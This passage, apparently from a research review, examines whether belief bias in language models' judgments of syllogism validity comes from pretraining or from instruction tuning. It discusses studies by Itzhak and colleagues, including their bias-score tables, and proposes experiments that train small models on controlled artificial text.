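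In the experiment by Maraia and colleagues, finetuning on a balanced set of arguments, including valid ones with unbelievable conclusions, removed most of the bias. This gives some support to the idea that a shortage of such examples causes the bias, but adding them could reduce it even if it had another cause.

### Does instruction tuning create the bias?

The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant could also be responsible. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared models before and after this training. It measured belief bias as accuracy on arguments where belief supports the right answer, minus accuracy on arguments made of nonsense words. The table shows this difference in points for valid arguments with believable conclusions and for invalid arguments with unbelievable ones.

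| Model before and after tuning | Valid, before | Valid, after | Invalid, before | Invalid, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 davinci, davinci-003 | 0 | 21 | 4 | 65 |
| T5, Flan-T5 | −3 | 50 | 3 | 39 |
| Mistral 7B, Mistral 7B Instruct | 1 | 26 | 5 | 31 |

The bias was close to zero before tuning and large afterwards in all three families. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that tuning introduces or amplifies such biases.

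However, a bias score near zero may only mean that a model was guessing or gave every argument the same answer. Among the GPT models, accuracy and bias rose together, which fits this explanation. Adding solved examples to the prompt did not bring out belief bias in the untuned models, so an unfamiliar format probably does not fully explain their low scores.

Chinchilla, which was trained only to predict text, showed substantial belief bias on syllogisms. Instruction tuning therefore isn't necessary for belief bias, though it may strengthen the bias or make it easier to see.

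A later study, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025), tried to separate the effects of the starting model from those of the tuning data. The researchers tuned two models that had only learned to predict text, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two collections of instructions. They repeated every combination three times with different random settings, then measured 32 biases in each resulting model.

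The evidence favoured the starting model, rather than the instructions used to tune it, as the source of the biases. Models that share the source of their biases should have similar bias scores. Judging by the published average distances between those scores, models with the same starting model were about 11% closer to each other than to the rest, compared with about 4% for models tuned on the same instructions and about 1% for random groupings. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned.

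An 11% difference is fairly small, so the starting model affects the biases less than the paper's title suggests. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design, not just training text, and the experiment doesn't show which of these differences shaped the biases. Random settings also affected the scores. Itzhak and colleagues repeated the original tuning three times, and the average scores had a correlation with those of the officially tuned versions of 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. A comparison of one tuned model with one untuned model may therefore partly reflect chance.

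OLMo's belief bias scores should be interpreted differently from T5's. After its original tuning, OLMo scored −32 points on valid arguments with believable conclusions and +53 on invalid arguments with unbelievable ones. In both cases, it labeled arguments "valid" less often when they were about real things than when they used nonsense words. The scores therefore mostly reflect a reaction to nonsense, with a smaller effect of belief. Flan-T5 scored 50 and 39, meaning it labeled arguments "valid" more often when their conclusions were believable than when they were nonsense, and less often when they were unbelievable, as belief bias predicts.

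The two studies by Itzhak and colleagues are compatible if tuning brings out tendencies that the starting model already has. In the later study, they call these tendencies a "latent bias", but they inferred it from answers and did not look for it in the activations. The methods of Bertolazzi and colleagues could test for it there. If the latent bias exists, the validity and believability directions should already overlap in OLMo before tuning.

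The later study changed only the instructions, so training on human preferences could still cause some biases. The earlier one compared davinci-002 with davinci-003, which also learned from human feedback. Belief bias rose from 19 to 21 points on valid arguments and from 55 to 65 on invalid ones, but OpenAI did not publish exactly how the two models differed. The best evidence that training for conversation creates a bias comes from Cheung and colleagues, who found a different bias, a preference for answering "no", only in the chat version of Llama 3.1.

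A direct test would vary the training text. Itzhak and colleagues considered training the same model on different collections of text but judged it too expensive. This may be feasible on a small scale, since Prystawski and Goodman trained their transformers from scratch. Researchers could train several small models on artificial text, controlling how often valid arguments have false premises. If the shortage of such arguments causes belief bias, the bias should shrink as they become more common. Researchers could also add passages with questions only about logical form to some of the texts, and check whether models trained on those texts learn to ignore believability when instructed to.
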